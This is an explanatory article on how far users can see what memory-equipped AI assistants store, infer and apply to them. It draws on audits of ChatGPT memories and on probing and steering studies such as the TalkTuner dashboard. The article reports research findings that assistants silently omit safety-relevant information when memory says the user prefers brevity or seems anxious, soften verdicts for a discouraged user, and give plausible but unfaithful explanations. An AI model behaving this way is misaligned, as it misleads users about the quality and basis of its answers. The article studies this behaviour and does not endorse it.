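# Whether users can inspect the criteria an AI assistant applies to them

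## Four things a user might inspect

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are conversational programs built on large language models. All three can now keep information about their users and draw on it in later conversations. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the rapid commercial adoption of this kind of memory. Because of this memory, two people who type the same question can get answers that differ in tone or length, and also in how frankly the assistant judges their work, which warnings it includes and what it refuses to do. Researchers call any such dependence on the user personalisation.

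A user may reasonably want to know what standard the assistant applies to them. That is harder to find out than it sounds, partly for technical reasons and partly because "seeing what the assistant knows about me" can mean at least four things. A user may read everything on file and still not know what the assistant infers from it, or how the inference changes the answer.

### What a language model computes

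A large language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic that combine each token's numbers with those of the tokens before it. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

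The fixed numbers in this arithmetic are the model's weights, or parameters. A model has billions of them, and developers set them by training on trillions of tokens, according to *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025). During training, the model predicts the next token of an existing text, and an automatic procedure shifts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. Further training on what makes a good answer then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Activations are the intermediate results that the arithmetic produces while processing a particular text. They change with every message, while the weights usually stay the same for everybody. Anything about a user that affects the answer has to pass through the activations.

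During training, models learn their own strategies for tasks such as judging business plans or comforting anxious people, rather than following rules that programmers wrote into the weights. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that these strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

### How an assistant adapts to a person

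A model with fixed weights retains nothing from one conversation to the next. Anything specific to a user must therefore reach it in some other way, and how much of it the user could read depends on how it gets there.

The simplest thing to inspect is the current conversation. If someone writes "this is probably a stupid idea, but", those words become part of the prompt, the whole text that the model continues, and can affect the reply even if no data is stored. Custom instructions are standing requests, such as "be direct with me", that the user types once and the software adds to later prompts. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) counts user instructions, personal attributes and past behaviour as material for a profile, and treats memory as a separate component.

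Stored memory also arrives as text in the prompt, but the user may not have written it. The software saves past chats, or has a model write notes about them, and later inserts a summary or the entries that seem relevant to the new request. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested assistants whose memory was a bullet list headed "Things you remember about the user from earlier conversations".

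Other methods leave no sentences for the user to read. Developers can train a small set of extra weights for each user, or compress a person's history into vectors, which are lists of numbers that enter the model alongside the words. *USER-LLM* (Liu and Ning, 2024), from Google Research, used vectors to represent histories of film ratings and product reviews. The language model received 32 tokens of input from each history, regardless of its length.

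A program separate from the language model can also act on the account. ChatGPT's age prediction uses a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. Accounts in that category get a more restricted service. Panzer (2026) reported in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* that the rollout began in January 2026.

### One plan, two verdicts

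In a hypothetical case, Ruth and Daniel send the same business plan to the same assistant. The plan is for a bakery that delivers bread by subscription, and it is weak because the business breaks even only if a third of the town's households sign up in the first year. The assistant tells Ruth that the plan will probably fail because it needs too many subscribers. It tells Daniel that his idea is warm and original and that some of the numbers are worth another look. Months earlier, Daniel had used the assistant for job applications and, after several rejections, told it he was close to giving up. Ruth had used it for recipes and spreadsheets.

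Daniel might ask to see any of the following.

| Object | What it is | In Daniel's case |
|---|---|---|
| Record | What the provider stores about a user: past chats, saved memories, summaries, files, account data | The chats about the rejections, perhaps a saved note |
| Inferred profile | What the model assumes about the user, whether or not anyone can read it as text | "Easily discouraged" |
| Criterion | The rule or learned dependence by which the profile changes the treatment | "Soften criticism if the user seems discouraged" |
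| Stated reason | The explanation that the assistant or its interface gives | "I focused on strengths because the plan is at an early stage" |

The stated reason in the last row sounds plausible but is wrong, because the plan was at the same early stage when Ruth sent it. An explanation is *faithful* when it names the factors that actually produced the response. Daniel never sees Ruth's answer, so he can't tell whether the explanation he got is faithful.

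In practice, it is easy to confuse a record of what the user said with a profile of what the system concluded. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) compares the memory designs of companion and assistant systems and finds that some may store only the user's statements, while others may also store the system's conclusions. One of the systems, GAIA, accepts the user's own statements as evidence and excludes the assistant's claims, which keeps the assistant's guesses from being treated as facts. Daniel himself said he felt close to giving up, for example, but the idea that he is easily discouraged is a conclusion drawn from one bad month. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a long-term study of a companion agent, recommends that memory views show statements and conclusions separately. Some of a profile may never be written as text, however. Researchers at Harvard built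 a dashboard that displays a chatbot's internal assumptions about its user's age, gender, class and race, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Inside the Black Box* describes as normally hidden.

Cahyono tested a situation close to Daniel's history. Five models each had a chat about an everyday matter, such as organising a garage or filling in a parking form, in which the user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. Each model then wrote notes for future use. Four of the models recorded the remark in 99 or 100 per cent of runs, and the fifth did so in 78 per cent. In a single line, one note by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna described the user as someone who gets anxious easily, which is a general trait, and added an instruction to "use gentle, reassuring language", which is part of a criterion.

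The note is only a fragment, though, and it leaves unclear whether "gentle" means kinder wording of the same verdict or a kinder verdict. In later answers on unrelated topics, four of the five models omitted important information more often than they did with neutral memory. But compared with the same earlier chat without the anxious remark, only DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a clear increase. The experiment is good evidence that models treat a passing remark as a lasting trait, but much weaker evidence that the remark alone makes them omit information.

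### The criterion as a function

A function makes the gap between profile and criterion easier to see:

response = f(request, profile)

The profile is an input. The criterion is the way f responds to that input. Liu and colleagues define a personalised language model in nearly the same form, as one that gives the most probable response *y* to a query *q* and a user's personal data *C*:

*y* = argmax P(*y* | *q*, *C*)

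For systems that put personal information into the prompt, they add a function φ that extracts the relevant part, so the model works from *q* and φ(*C*). Here *C* is the record, φ(*C*) supplies the stored part of the profile, and *f* covers everything that happens afterwards.

Suppose Daniel opens a settings page and finds the entry "easily discouraged". He has learned one input to f, but not whether f softens the wording, leaves out the subscriber problem, raises the overall verdict or ignores the entry. He has seen only f(plan, discouraged), and it would help to compare that with f(plan, not discouraged). Even Ruth's answer is an imperfect substitute for the second value, because her profile differs from his in other ways too.

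Assistants quite often ignore a stored entry. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* that a system may never retrieve a stored preference, and that a retrieved preference may be in the prompt but have no effect. They use "user model" only for information that the system supplies or assembles to guide a decision, whatever its format.

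*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) measured how often AI systems act on the user preferences they can recall. Each of 1,000 preferences was tested in two ways. One test asked for the fact directly ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?"). The other set a task in which the fact ought to matter, such as suggesting a place and a packing list for a spring picnic, without mentioning it. The best of the 16 systems acted on no more than about two-thirds of the preferences they could recall. The results also depended on how the software presented the user's history. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3 per cent of what it recalled when given the whole history, and on 54.6 per cent when a memory system called Mem0 handled the same material. Most of the systems ran on that rather old model, so newer assistants may well do better. But the result means users can't assume that everything listed on a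 memory page shapes the answers they get.

One interviewee in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a study of memory and privacy in conversational AI, wanted the assistant to indicate when a stored fact was shaping an answer, and why.

### A true record and a false profile

Suppose a user's record is correct and complete: she once told her assistant that she likes short, simple answers, and it saved exactly that. Cahyono tested this case on 100 everyday decisions, each with two or three pieces of information that could change the decision or protect the user. With neutral memory, between 4 and 16 per cent of answers left out at least one of them, depending on the model. With the preference for short answers in memory, between 12 and 64 per cent did. The rate rose from 16 to 64 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4 to 14 per cent for Claude Haiku 5.5. Of the answers that left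 something out, 78 to 96 per cent gave no sign of it.

Brevity did not force these omissions, since Gemini kept the safety warning about distance in a 23-word answer about where to set up a generator. The saved line also led Gemini to make decisions for the user. On questions that depend on the user's own priorities, such as term versus whole life insurance, it picked an option without laying out the trade-off in 38 per cent of answers, while the models almost never did so with neutral memory. This is a preprint by a single author, other language models graded the answers, and several of the tested models are light, cheap ones, so the exact rates may not carry over to a paid assistant. However, all five models changed in the same direction. A user who checks her memory page finds one true sentence about length, with nothing to correct and no mention that short answers may omit safety warnings.

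In the opposite case, the user knows the criterion but the system's profile of them is false. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT may reduce graphic violence, sexual or violent roleplay, risky viral challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting when the system places an account in its teen category. It also names some of the signals used for the prediction, including general topics, times of day and the age of the account. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* adds the user's stated age. The system can still place a user in the teen category even if they gave an adult's date of birth at sign-up.

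The classifier might label a 34-year-old novelist a minor if she opened her account last month and writes about school life late at night. She could look up the rule, at least in outline, and see her age category in her settings. She would then know roughly what f does and exactly which profile went into it, but the profile would be false. She would need to correct that input, not learn more about f, and OpenAI lets her do so with a selfie or identity document that an outside company, Persona, checks. She still couldn't see which signals led to the prediction, because that step comes before f.

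Correcting the novelist's age category removes the teen restrictions, but the user who likes short answers has no error to correct. If she deletes the line, she removes an accurate record of her preference.

### What keeps each object out of sight

In her 2016 article *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in algorithms. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises them as deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy (reading code is a specialist skill), and a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and the scale and style of human reasoning. Her division also fits assistants with memory well, though she was not writing about them.

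Secrecy can hide part of each of the four objects. The provider chooses which stored data to display, whether to publish the instructions it adds to every prompt and how much to reveal about a classifier. It can also have the interface give a reason that it knows is incomplete. In each case, somebody already has the hidden information in usable form and could release it. Illiteracy hides what a provider might willingly release but only specialists could use, such as raw logs, a classifier's code or a profile stored as vectors. It hides little of a record written in plain sentences.

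The mismatch hides the criterion and the part of the profile that exists only as activations. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a study of machine learning in medicine, describes this form of opacity as reasoning that no one can explain in terms humans can understand. The dependence of Daniel's verdict on his discouragement is spread over billions of weights and isn't written anywhere in them as a sentence that could be disclosed. If his assistant's developers published every weight, Daniel would still not understand the criterion, and the developers wouldn't either without further analysis.

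Users can read the reason an assistant states, so the only doubt is whether it faithfully describes how the assistant reached its response. *The What, the Why, and the How* argues that explanation capacities can address both illiteracy and the mismatch. But an assistant's explanation usually comes from the same model, through the same sort of computation, as the response it explains. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) makes the philosophical point that a running model also lacks clear access to its own workings. If so, when Daniel asks his assistant why it was kind, the answer is another output he has to interpret.

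*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) classifies opacity differently and includes a category that Burrell's three don't cover. "Deep" opacity concerns what information new methods or additional data could reveal in existing data. For example, Daniel can read every chat on file and still not know what next year's model will infer from them.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) takes Burrell's point that different forms of opacity need different remedies and applies it to AI governance. A law requiring providers to show users their whole record would end secrecy about the record but would not make f any less opaque.

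Opacity also depends on who is looking. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, treats it as relative to an agent, and Facchini and Termine tie it to a person's purposes, background knowledge and abilities. An engineer at the provider can read the hidden instructions that Daniel cannot. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) calls language models opaque in principle as well as in practice. But when Humphreys says an agent cannot possibly know something, he means it is impossible given limited time, money and computing power, and those limits can change. Daniel's purpose is also narrower than an engineer's. The only thing he needs to know about f is whether the verdict on his bakery would have been different if he had never mentioned the rejections.

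## What memory pages show and omit

The record is the easiest of the four objects to display, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all now have a settings page that shows some of it. Daniel, whose weak bakery plan got a kinder verdict than Ruth's, could look there for his job rejections. The page's contents will depend on the assistant and the version of its memory system, because providers keep rebuilding these systems and changing what they display.

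### From a list to a summary

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in April 2024 as a list of short notes, which it calls saved memories. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the announcement of its current memory system, ChatGPT wrote these notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a July trip to Singapore. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, found traces of this process in users' exported data. The language model could send a sentence about the user to a tool called bio, which stored it for later conversations. Users could read the list and delete any note.

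That list was nearly complete in one sense. OpenAI compares the early system to someone who took a few notes and forgot the rest, so a fact that wasn't on the list or in the user's custom instructions generally didn't reach the next chat. But the notes went out of date, and a line about an upcoming trip stayed there after the trip was over.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that built a memory from many of a user's past conversations without being asked. From then on, the list of saved memories no longer covered everything that carried over between chats. OpenAI's picture of the settings from this period shows a switch for chat history and a button for managing saved memories. Users could turn the new process off, but they had a line-by-line list only of their saved memories.

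Memory Sources, which OpenAI introduced on 5 May 2026, applies to individual ChatGPT answers. The user can open Sources below a personalised answer to see which saved memories, past chats, custom instructions, files or connected emails contributed, and can correct or delete some of them. OpenAI cautioned in its launch announcement, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), that the view may list some of the most relevant past chats rather than every chat that ChatGPT searched and used. VentureBeat pointed out that companies that already log what their AI systems retrieve now have a second, incomplete account that could conflict with the first.

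ChatGPT's current memory system, which arrived in June 2026, replaces separate notes with a broad memory that it updates continually, so a trip to Singapore planned for July becomes a past trip once the month is over. Users can read a memory summary, correct it, add to it or tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* describes the summary as a complement to Memory Sources, since the summary covers what ChatGPT has gathered overall and Sources covers what it used for a particular answer. Where OpenAI offers the option, users can switch back to the old list. OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT for more detail than the summary gives, but the model writes a new reply each time, which may not match what the system has stored.

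OpenAI reports that the new system does better on tests of three abilities: recalling a fact about the user when it helps, respecting preferences such as a vegetarian diet, and accounting for the passage of time. These tests measure how well ChatGPT uses what it remembers. OpenAI gives no figure for how much of that memory the summary displays, so someone reading the summary can't tell from these results how much it omits.

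The redesign gave users more current memories but replaced a precise list with a summary. The old list showed the stored items themselves, though some might be out of date. The summary only describes stored material, which users don't see directly.

### What the summary and Sources leave out

OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes the summary as a high-level view. It may omit less relevant details, details that are "unsuitable for the summary", and details from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. OpenAI doesn't define "unsuitable". The term could plausibly cover a line such as "easily discouraged", in which case Daniel would see only the entries about baking and job applications.

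Sources may not show every factor that shaped a response either. Before answering, ChatGPT may use remembered details, such as the user's location or diet, to word a web search, so the answer is based on different search results. An answer with no Sources under it may still have used the user's history.

Turning Memory off also doesn't end every use of personal context. OpenAI keeps what it calls limited safety and security uses for rare, high-risk situations. These also apply in temporary chats, which otherwise don't create or update memories. There is a reasonable case for this, since a safeguard wouldn't protect many people if those in danger could switch it off. OpenAI classes these uses as separate from personalisation, but the difference is smaller for users, because information about them still changes how ChatGPT treats them and the memory settings can't be used to stop this.

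### How Claude and Gemini compare

Anthropic also replaced its memory system in 2026. The old version summarized a user's chats every 24 hours. The new one saves short files on individual topics during the conversation, without waiting for the user to ask. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, the settings list everything Claude remembers, and users can read, edit or delete each file. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. Users who switch this on see a notice each time Claude saves something sensitive.

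On paid plans, Claude can also draw on past chats directly by searching them. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the search appears in the conversation and the answer cites the original chats.

A Claude user sees the stored files, while a ChatGPT user on the current system sees a summary. But the claim that the list is complete comes from Anthropic itself, and it covers only what Claude has stored, not what the model may assume about someone from the current conversation.

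Gemini began using past chats automatically in August 2025, with the setting on by default (9to5Google, 2025). Free users outside Europe started to get the feature in February 2026 and can ask Gemini whether it used any information from past chats (9to5Google, 2026). Gemini may show the label "Previous chats" or "Your saved info" below an answer. Google acknowledges in its help pages *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* and *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* that Gemini sometimes displays these labels incorrectly. For material from connected apps such as Gmail, Google says only that Gemini will try to reference or explain what it used.

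Google has since added a Memory summary of its own. Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* describes a bulleted list, sorted into categories such as career and interests, in which users can rewrite or delete any line. A memory history shows what changed and when. Access is still limited to users in the United States who are at least 18, use English and have an active Google AI plan, according to India TV News' *Google Gemini gets new Memory Summary tool*, although one outlet reportedly opened the feature with a free account.

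In TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary*, a reviewer found the summary of their chats detailed and largely right, except that it failed to distinguish their real interests from things they had typed only to test Gemini. Users can easily fix such an error once they see it. Without the page, the reviewer might have noticed only that Gemini kept bringing up an odd subject in unrelated answers.

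All three assistants keep the memory separate from the chats behind it, so a user who removes one often leaves the other in place.

| What the user does | What remains | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" in ChatGPT | The chat, file or email that contains the fact | OpenAI |
| Deletes a ChatGPT chat | Any separate saved memory from that chat | OpenAI |
| Turns ChatGPT's Memory off | Past chats, which can supply new memories if the user turns it on again | OpenAI |
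| Deletes a Claude chat | The memory entries from that chat | Anthropic |
| Pauses Claude's memory | The existing entries, which Claude doesn't use during the pause | Anthropic |
| Deletes a line from Gemini's summary | The original conversation | TechRadar |
| Turns Gemini's Memory off | What Gemini has already learned | Engadget |

Someone who wants ChatGPT to forget a fact may have to remove it from the summary, the saved memories, regular and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. OpenAI may still keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

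### Two audits of ChatGPT's saved memories

Most of this information comes from the companies that run the systems. Two research teams have independently studied what ChatGPT saved to memory, using chat histories that users donated.

Dash and colleagues analysed data that 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, had obtained through their legal right of access. The data from 65 of these users contained 2,050 memory entries. To see whether the user or ChatGPT had started each entry, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "save" or "forget". Only 84 entries, or 4 per cent, followed a message with such a request. ChatGPT created the other 96 per cent without a request that the search could detect.

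Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, got almost the same result from a larger and quite different group. In February 2026 they collected the histories of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, of whom 766 had memory entries. Their search for commands covered English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for misspellings. Of 7,051 memory updates, 95.36 per cent were made without a command from the user.

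The two audits agree, which strengthens the finding. It is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of saved memories as dependent on strong cues, at least if the typical cue was an instruction to remember something. But users may still have known about or wanted some of the automatic entries. OpenAI told users on its help page at the time that ChatGPT might save useful details without their asking. ChatGPT also showed a notice for some new memories, although the notice didn't always appear in Zaman and Hoque's own trials. Neither audit measured how many of the entries users would have approved.

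Dash and colleagues then had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, label what the entries contained. It classified 28 per cent of them as containing personal data under the EU's data protection law (the GDPR). Seven per cent contained data from the law's specially protected categories, most often health. OpenAI had said it trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user asked.

GPT-4o also classified 52 per cent of the entries as containing psychological content. The researchers defined this broadly, as any reference to a mental state. Of these entries, 73 per cent recorded desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, and 14 per cent recorded emotions. But some entries were intimate. One described a fear of failure, especially over major career decisions, and another recorded that the user felt lonely at times despite having friends and family.

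The audit's best-known figure for accuracy is that 84 per cent of memories were directly grounded in what the user had said. The underlying measurement is weaker than that. On average, 84 per cent of the words in an entry also occurred somewhere in the user's conversation or earlier memories. The overlap with the message that triggered the entry was only 47 per cent. Words can match while the meaning differs, so a second test is more informative. In that test GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the user's history:

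| GPT-4o's judgement | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Directly stated, paraphrased or summarised | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

In one weakly supported case, someone asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana. That's a fair guess, but the person may have been making a playlist for a friend. The weakly supported and unsupported entries together total about three for each person who had any memories. Some of those entries may be correct, because users had uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to.

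An entry based on what the user said can also mislead, because it leaves out when or why they said it. In one example from Zaman and Hoque, a user asks about a cough, and the memory then states in the present tense that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough" and a low evening fever. In another, the memory records outpatient treatment for opioid addiction as a fixed attribute of the person. In later conversations, the assistant then treats an old complaint as a lasting trait.

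These are illustrations, and the researchers don't count how often the change occurred. To protect the donors, they also had a language model replace identifying details in the examples with invented ones. Cahyono's experiment with the anxious remark is firmer evidence of the same tendency, because it controlled what the user had said.

The health statistics in this second audit also need caution. The researchers used Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to sort the entries, and it classed 2,899 of them, or 41 per cent, as health disclosures. But it gave 5,760 entries the lowest risk score, which the instructions reserved for texts with no personal health data, so at least 1,608 entries received both that score and the health disclosure label. The largest category of "health disclosure" consisted of details such as age, gender or occupation. If entries with the lowest risk score are excluded,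 about 18 per cent contained health information.

Language models did much of the labelling in both studies, and their reliability varied with the task. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators 74 per cent of the time on personal data and 93 per cent on psychological content. Zaman and Hoque's reviewers accepted 188 of the 200 labels they checked.

The age of the memory system matters more. Both teams read only the notes that ChatGPT stored through the bio tool. From April 2025, chat history could also influence answers, so even at the time the audits missed part of what shaped them. All the data predate June 2026, so neither audit covers the newer synthesised memory. That system may handle old symptoms better, since it revises memories of past trips, or it may combine scattered remarks into broader conclusions, but nobody has published figures on either.

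The audits will be harder to repeat on the new system. According to Zaman and Hoque, ChatGPT's data export no longer contains memory entries, to the best of their knowledge. Anthropic includes all memory data in Claude's exports, so researchers could attempt a similar audit of Claude.

### An accurate list without weights

Despite these limits, the audits suggest that most saved memories were roughly right, and a readable, mostly accurate record is an improvement for users. Dash and colleagues point out that older platforms inferred their users' interests from behaviour and typically kept the results hidden in proprietary systems. Someone who opens a memory page can recognise a wrong sentence and delete it without any technical skill. If Daniel found a line about his fear of failure, he could also make a good first guess at why the assistant was so gentle with his plan.

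Readable notes also let people anticipate what an assistant will store. Dash and colleagues trained small open models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking, and human raters judged roughly four-fifths of the imitations close to the originals. The researchers then used such models to suggest less personal wording before the user sends a message. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a question about strategies for quitting. In a test on 36 messages, nearly all the reworded versions revealed less about the user, and most of the answers were just as useful.

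The record doesn't show how much each item counts. OpenAI's advertisement for the June 2026 system, for example, shows two ChatGPT answers to the same request for help with a trip to Singapore. One was written without memory, and the other draws on three remembered facts: the user enjoys wildlife photography, wants strong air conditioning and prefers a quiet dinner to a crowded bar.

On a memory page, those preferences would look equally important. In the answer, any hotel must have air conditioning, while photography largely determines the choice of sights. The dinner preference changes where the user eats. Without memory, ChatGPT sends the user to a hawker centre, a food hall with shared tables, on the first evening, but with memory it puts hawker centres last of five recommendations and favours restaurants that take reservations. It also mentions a dislike of cramped solo seating, which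 isn't among the three preferences OpenAI lists for the example.

Readers can see how the preferences affected that answer because ChatGPT mentions them and OpenAI printed the other version alongside. Daniel has neither the mentions nor a second version to compare. If he opened Sources under the verdict on his bakery and found the chat about his job rejections, the entry wouldn't show what ChatGPT had used it for.

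Daniel could select "Don't mention this again". ChatGPT should then refer to the rejections less often, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether they would still affect how gently it judges his plans. If they did, he would have removed the only visible sign of their effect.

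## Reading what a model assumes about its user

A memory page can only show text. If Daniel turned memory off and began a new chat with "this is probably a stupid idea, but", the page would stay empty, yet the model could still treat him as someone who needs encouragement. That assumption would exist only in the activations, the numbers the model computes while processing his message.

Daniel could ask the assistant what it assumes about him, but models' explanations of their own workings are often convincing and wrong. Some researchers have therefore tried to read these assumptions directly from a model's activations.

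### How a probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts an attribute, such as the user's age group, from a language model's activations. To train one, researchers need conversations with known labels ("this user is a teenager"). They run each conversation through the language model, record the activations at one layer and one point in the text, and train the probe to predict the label from those numbers, leaving the language model unchanged.

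Most probes of this kind are linear. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, a layer represents each token with 5,120 numbers, and the probe has one weight for each of them. It multiplies every number by its weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(x₁θ₁ + x₂θ₂ + … + x₅₁₂₀θ₅₁₂₀), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The x's are the activations and the θ's are the weights. For example, with only two activations, 2 and −1, and weights of 0.5 and 0.3, the sum is 0.7 and the probability is 67 per cent. Training adjusts the weights until teenagers' conversations score high and everyone else's score low. The researchers then test the probe on conversations they kept out of training.

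A linear probe's high accuracy shows only that the language model's activations contain information about the attribute. If a user mentions the school bus, the activations will carry some information about the user's age, even if the model would have given a pensioner the same answer. Researchers often go further and take high accuracy as a sign that the model has already inferred the attribute, because a linear probe can compute very little itself.

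Steering tests whether the information matters. A probe's weights define a direction, and researchers can push the activations along it while the model writes its answer:

x′ = x + N·v

In this formula, v is the direction and N is the strength of the push. If a push towards "teenager" produces an answer suited to a teenager, the direction affects behaviour. If only the probe's reading changes, the probe has detected something the model doesn't use for that answer.

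### The TalkTuner dashboard

TalkTuner, a Harvard dashboard that displays a chatbot's assumptions about its user, combines probes with steering. Chen, Wu and colleagues built it on Llama-2-Chat-13B and describe it in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). They needed thousands of conversations with labelled users and couldn't readily find real ones, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write them. In one prompt, they requested a conversation with a male user and told the model to make sure it reflected his gender.

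The team generated 13,900 conversations covering four attributes, namely age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. As a check, GPT-4 guessed the attribute from each conversation. Its guesses matched the intended label in 88 per cent of cases for age, 93 for gender and 95 for socioeconomic status, but it couldn't judge education reliably. The team dropped a non-binary category because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

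Chen and colleagues trained two sets of probes. For the *reading probes*, they added an unfinished sentence to the conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at its last token. For the *control probes*, they recorded the activations at the end of the user's message, just before the model answers. The reading probes were slightly more accurate, but the control probes worked better for steering the model.

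To test the steering, the team wrote 30 questions for each attribute, choosing ones whose answers might depend on that attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, each steered towards a different one of two contrasting groups, and asked GPT-4 to match the answers to the groups. Guessing would get about half the pairs right, while with the control probes GPT-4 correctly matched 93 per cent for gender, 97 per cent for socioeconomic status and all of them for age and education.

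Some effects of steering were hard to foresee. When someone asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered it towards assuming the user had low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

The finished dashboard sat beside the chat window and showed the most likely value of each attribute with a percentage. All four attributes started as "unknown" and changed as the conversation went on. Users could also lock an attribute to a value, for example by setting "male" to 100 per cent, and have the chatbot answer again.

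Nineteen people tested a display of what a chatbot assumed about them. They asked for a birthday party outfit, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan, using a plain chatbot for one task, the display for another and the display with controls for the third. Eight were surprised that the chatbot had a model of them or that the model was so accurate. Five found the model uncomfortable to see, though one participant said that if such a model was always there, she would rather see it and adjust it. On average, participants rated their wish to see the display 6.1 out of 7.

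The controls revealed behaviour the team had not expected. One man asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he set his socioeconomic status to low. Three participants got more detailed answers after they set their gender to male. A fourth, a woman, also found the answers better with that setting, but said it made her sad that it didn't match her actual profile.

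The same man kept getting suggestions for dresses from the chatbot, although he had never mentioned his gender. The dashboard listed him as female, which was incorrect but matched how the chatbot was treating him. Chen and colleagues saw several such cases.

They also report that after six turns the dashboard was right 78 per cent of the time, averaged over age, gender and education. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because all 19 participants were adults with degrees and 11 were women. A program that always answered "adult, college-educated, female" would have scored above 80 per cent. Over the whole conversation, the dashboard was also less accurate for women (59 per cent) than for men (70 per cent). The study is better evidence of how people react to such a display than of how far they can trust it, though most of the participants were students or researchers.

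### How much the wording gives away

The probes did much better on the synthetic conversations, where the reading probes were 94 to 98 per cent accurate. In the October preprint *How High Is 0.6?*, independent researcher Garg (2026) examined whether those scores require a language model. Garg trained an ordinary text classifier on the conversations the Harvard team had released. The classifier used only single words, pairs of words and short strings of letters, and had no access to Llama's activations.

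| Attribute | Reading probe | Wording alone | Control probe | Steering success with control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

A classifier trained on the wording alone predicts every attribute about as well as the reading probes do, and slightly better than the control probes. This is less surprising because the models that wrote the conversations were told to let the attribute show. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, which suggests that it had partly learned GPT-3.5's habits in playing a teenager or a rich person, rather than anything about the user.

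Garg proposes that researchers read every probe score against two reference points. The *floor* is what a chosen set of simple inputs already predicts, in this case the wording. The *ceiling* is the best prediction that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and a normalised score gives the share of it that the probe recovers:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Nobody can calculate the ceiling for these conversations, so Garg sets it to 1, the highest possible value. For gender, the reading probe then gets

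U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25

or 0.27 from the unrounded figures. The probe recovers about a quarter of what the wording leaves unexplained. But the headroom is so small that one more percentage point of accuracy would raise U from 0.25 to about 0.38. For this reason Garg prefers to compare the raw scores here, and each reading probe's score falls within the floor's margin of error.

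The method doesn't reject every probe. Garg also applied it to an earlier claim that Llama 2 represents where places are in the world. Spelling alone explained 61 per cent of the variation in location, but the probe on the largest model explained 91 per cent, a gain equal to about three-quarters of the variation that spelling left unexplained.

The Harvard team's probes generally became more accurate at deeper layers, which the team took as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text. However, a reading probe uses a single token at the end of the conversation, and at early layers that token holds little information from the words before it. Accuracy would therefore rise with depth even if the model only gathered words that hint at the user's traits and never inferred anything from them.

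Garg concludes only that the published accuracies cannot establish that the model has an inferred profile of its user, usually called a user model in this research. The model may still have one. Testing whether it does would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

### What steering adds

Garg's method deliberately leaves out whether the model uses the information, but TalkTuner's steering experiments test this. A word-counting classifier can match a probe's accuracy, but it provides no way to change what Llama writes. The control probes all predicted the attributes slightly less accurately than the word-counting classifier, yet pushing Llama's activations along the probes' directions changed nearly all the answers as intended. Llama therefore has internal directions that correspond to age, gender, education and class, and they can affect its advice.

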